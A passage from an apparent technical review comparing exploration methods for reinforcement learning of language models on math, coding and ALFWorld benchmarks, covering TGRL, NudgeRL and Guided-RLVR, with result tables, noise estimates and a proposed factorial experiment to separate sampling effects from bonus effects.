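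| 1.4 | 0.923 | 0.900 | never |
| 1.6 | 0.975 | 0.948 | 110 |

They chose a hot temperature of 1.2 because it learned fastest, although 1.6 ended higher. They attribute the poor result at 0.8 to too small a gap between the two temperatures. The sweep can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the hot temperature, since both change together.

Over five evaluation seeds, the 14B model scored 57.3% ± 3.8 on AIME 2024 after GRPO and 64.2% ± 4.1 after TGRL. On AIME 2025 the scores were 43.2% ± 1.8 and 48.7% ± 3.5, and on AMC 2023 they were 92.4% ± 1.2 and 91.9% ± 0.4. If these variations are independent, the three tests alone give the six-benchmark average a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for GRPO and 0.9 for TGRL. The 2.4-point gap between the two methods is then about two standard deviations of the difference, while the entropy bonus's gain of 0.8 could easily be chance.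 All five evaluations used the same trained models, so scores from separate training runs would probably vary more.

Other results also suggest that the scores are noisy by a point or more. TGRL scored 67.1% with two cold and two hot rollouts and 68.1% with three cold and one hot, although the first split trains on more hot rollouts. Doubling the group size to eight raised GRPO to 67.9% but left TGRL at 69.1%.

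TGRL's gains extend beyond mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 to 62.1%, compared with 55.1% for GRPO. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a 7B model succeeded 86.7% of the time with TGRL and 74.8% with GRPO. Neither comparison includes an ordinary entropy bonus.

### Steering the samples directly

Hints can come from a source that doesn't know the answer. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, GPT-4o mini, to suggest two relevant strategies per problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", without checking whether they would work. Its method, NudgeRL, attaches a randomly chosen strategy to about half the rollouts. It also trains the policy to produce the successful hinted rollouts without the hint.

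Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained using NudgeRL with eight rollouts per prompt averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 45.4% with eight rollouts, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. Random strategies worked better than those ranked most helpful, which suggests that variety mattered more than the quality of the hint. But NudgeRL also changes the advantages and the loss, and the main comparison includes no exploration bonus.

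*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares guided sampling with bonuses. A small neural network, the controller, detects sentence endings where the model is uncertain about what comes next. It then picks a word such as "However" or "Since" and raises its probability to 50%. For a word with probability p, this adds ln((1 − p)/p) to its logit, or about 4.6 when p is 1%. Each group has eight guided rollouts and two ordinary ones. Correct guided answers in mathematics can also receive a small bonus if the reasoning made the answer easier for the model to predict.

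The two competing methods are ENT, which adds an entropy term to the advantage, and REP, the representation-based bonus by Tuyls and colleagues. Each score is the average of ten results in mathematics and programming, five measured by pass@1 and five by pass@16 or pass@128.

| Exploration method | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Qwen3-4B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.0% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
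| ENT | 55.6% | 56.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| REP | 57.3% | 56.1% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| Guided-RLVR | 58.4% | 57.6% | 72.6% | 71.7% |

Guided sampling scored highest in all four settings. But on Qwen3-4B, the representation bonus with ordinary sampling achieved more than three quarters of guided sampling's gain, which seems inconsistent with the view that bonuses matter little. The table has no scores for the untrained models, so the bonus may have prevented damage from GRPO instead of helping the model find anything new.

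The bonuses did not make the rollouts more varied, at least on Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues measured the share of equations in each answer that appeared in no other answer to the same problem. With 128 answers per problem, this share was 16% for Guided-RLVR and 13% for GRPO. Both ENT and REP scored below GRPO on this measure and on a measure of how much the wording varied.

### An experiment that could apportion the effect

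The cleanest test would cross the two kinds of change. In the simplest version, one set of runs has neither change, one has only the new sampling design, one has only the bonus, and one has both. If their average scores are Y₀, Y_S, Y_B and Y_SB, the effects are

$$\text{sampling}=\tfrac12\big[(Y_S-Y_0)+(Y_{SB}-Y_B)\big]$$

$$\text{bonus}=\tfrac12\big[(Y_B-Y_0)+(Y_{SB}-Y_S)\big]$$

$$\text{interaction}=Y_{SB}-Y_S-Y_B+Y_0$$

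A large interaction would mean that the gain has no single source, because each change depends on the other.

A fair comparison should give each method the same total computation, including hints and discarded rollouts, not just the same number of rollouts. NudgeRL used fewer tokens than GRPO with eight rollouts (9.0 million against 10.8 million) but 44% more computation, because it processes each answer again without the hint. The methods should also be tuned with equal effort, since the entropy bonus in the TGRL comparison beat GRPO at one weight and did worse at another.

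The precision of the comparison also depends on the number of training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs per condition give a standard error of 0.45 points for each main effect and 0.9 for the interaction. Useful measures would include pass@1, pass@256 and the number of problems the trained model solves that the base model had failed in many attempts.

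Another pair of runs could test how a bonus works. One model would train with the bonus, and a second would train without it on the first model's rollouts, with a correction for off-policy data. If the second model did equally well, the bonus would have helped by changing the samples. If not, much of the bonus's effect would come from how it distributes credit.

It is not clear that anyone has run such a factorial experiment at matched compute. None of the studies compared here did. TGRL's ablation adds one component after another, so it can't measure interactions. Yang and colleagues come closest, with three of the four conditions on 500 MATH problems:

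| Sampling | Bonus for predictable answers | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Guided | No | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Guided | Yes | 65.6% | 80.6% |

Guided sampling alone produced almost no improvement here, but adding the bonus produced a gain. Without a test of the bonus under ordinary sampling, it is unclear whether the bonus needed the guided rollouts.
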